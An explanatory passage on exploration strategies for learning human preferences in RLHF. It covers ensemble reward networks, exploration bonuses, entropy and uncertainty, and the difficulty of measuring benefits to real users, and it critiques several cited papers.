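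In both experiments, the agent asks about one pair of answers for every prompt, however confident it is, so neither tests whether a confident agent stops exploring. Confidence only affects which pair it chooses. If all 100 networks made the same wrong prediction about people's preferences, the agent would tend to ask about something else.

Asghari and colleagues make such agreement less likely by starting the networks from different random settings and adding a fixed random network to each. The networks tend to disagree until the data leads them to agree. But all the networks take their description of an answer from the same language model, so if it leaves out something people care about, their disagreement may not reveal the gap.

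### Rewarding a model for unusual answers

Passive exploration can easily miss a good answer that the language model rarely gives. If the model gives the best answer to a prompt once in 10,000 tries, there is an 82% chance that it won't appear in 1,000 pairs of answers.

One remedy is to make the reward model score answers higher when their value is uncertain. The language model then gives those answers more often, and people get a chance to judge them. *Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration* (2025) describes this kind of exploration bonus and reports that earlier researchers proved that it uses data efficiently.

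Developers usually penalise a language model for moving too far from a reference model, often an earlier version of itself. One exploration bonus grows with the highest value of reward minus penalty that the language model could achieve. Li, Oh and Li (2025) prove in *General Exploratory Bonus for Optimistic Exploration in RLHF* that, with the usual penalty, adding this bonus does not change how the language model behaves.

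The reward model can increase the bonus by raising every answer's score by the same amount. This doesn't change how the answers rank, so it doesn't encourage the language model to try new ones. With some other penalties, the bonus favours answers that the reference model already gives often. A bonus could still work if designers fixed the average score, because the reward model couldn't then raise every score at once.

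Li and colleagues propose a bonus that favours answers the reference model rarely gives, and in their tests it generally outperformed passive exploration. But an answer can be rare without its value being uncertain. A language model seldom answers a question about pasta in Latin, and we already know that most people wouldn't want it to. For an agent that serves people, rarity is therefore a crude guide to which of their preferences are still uncertain.

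*Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (2025) instead changes how the agent samples answers, and proves a limit on the agent's regret. Such a guarantee describes how fast an agent learns if the proof's assumptions hold, but it doesn't show that real people's choices meet them.

### Measuring the benefit to real people

The language-model experiments with simulated choices don't show whether exploration makes real people better off over months or years. A music or video service could measure this by recommending more unfamiliar things to a random group of users, but the test would have to run that long.

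In the lunch example, trying the new dish loses 0.1 on average on the first day and gains 0.2 every day after that. Exploring would therefore look harmful in a one-day experiment but clearly beneficial in a one-month experiment.

The service would also have to keep the two groups' data separate. Suppose the exploring group discovers a good song by an unknown band, and the service then recommends it to everyone. Both groups benefit, but only the exploring group sat through the bad songs. Comparing the groups would make exploration look harmful even if it had made everyone better off.

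Even a well-run experiment of this kind would measure only what the service records. If the service records hours of listening, the experiment can't show whether people are happier with the music or just find it harder to stop. This limitation matters especially for systems that can change what people want.

### Varied answers and uncertain beliefs

The entropy of a language model's answers can fall without the agent becoming any surer what people want, as experiments by Asghari and colleagues show. While they were collecting choices, their language model picked each next word at random from the five most likely, so that the answers would differ enough to compare. When they tested it, it always picked the most likely word. This removed all randomness from its answers but didn't change how much the 100 networks disagreed about people's preferences.

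Conversely, an assistant could write a different birthday poem every time while being completely but wrongly sure that the person likes poems.

Still, a loss of variety can make preferences harder to learn. Suppose a model gives answers with the same meaning 99% of the time. Two random samples then differ in meaning only about 2% of the time, so 1,000 comparisons include about 20 that could reveal which meaning people prefer. Dwaracherla and colleagues' passive agent keeps sampling until it gets two different answers, but this doesn't help much if only the wording differs. The reward model may remain very uncertain about what people want, and more comparisons would do little to reduce that uncertainty.

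Much of the work on keeping entropy high concerns tasks whose answers a computer can check, such as mathematics problems. *Epistemic Uncertainty for Test-Time Discovery* (2026) cites two methods that keep entropy high and so stop a model from settling too early on one approach to such tasks. The goal of these tasks is clear, even though the model may not know how to reach it. Success on them is therefore weak evidence that keeping entropy high helps a system learn someone's preferences.

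*Uncertainty-Aware Exploratory Direct Preference Optimization for Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) does link variety to uncertainty, in models that answer questions about images. It adds a factor $\lambda$ that depends on how uncertain the model is at each step of its answer. With the usual penalty for moving away from a reference model, the best probability for each option $a$ is then proportional to

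$$\pi_{\text{ref}}(a)^{1/\lambda}\,\exp\!\left(\frac{Q(a)}{\beta\lambda}\right)$$

where $\pi_{\text{ref}}(a)$ is the reference model's probability for that option, $Q(a)$ is how good the option is, and $\beta$ is the strength of the penalty. Suppose that two options are equally good and the reference model gives them probabilities of 90% and 10%. If $\lambda$ is 1, those probabilities stay the same. If $\lambda$ is 2, they become 75% and 25%, so the model tries the less familiar option more often.

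But this model's uncertainty is about what an image shows, not about what the person wants. A similar method could make an assistant vary its suggestions more when it was unsure of someone's tastes. The assistant would learn from the variety only if it received the person's reactions, and if it was sure of a false belief about those tastes, it would have no reason to vary its suggestions.
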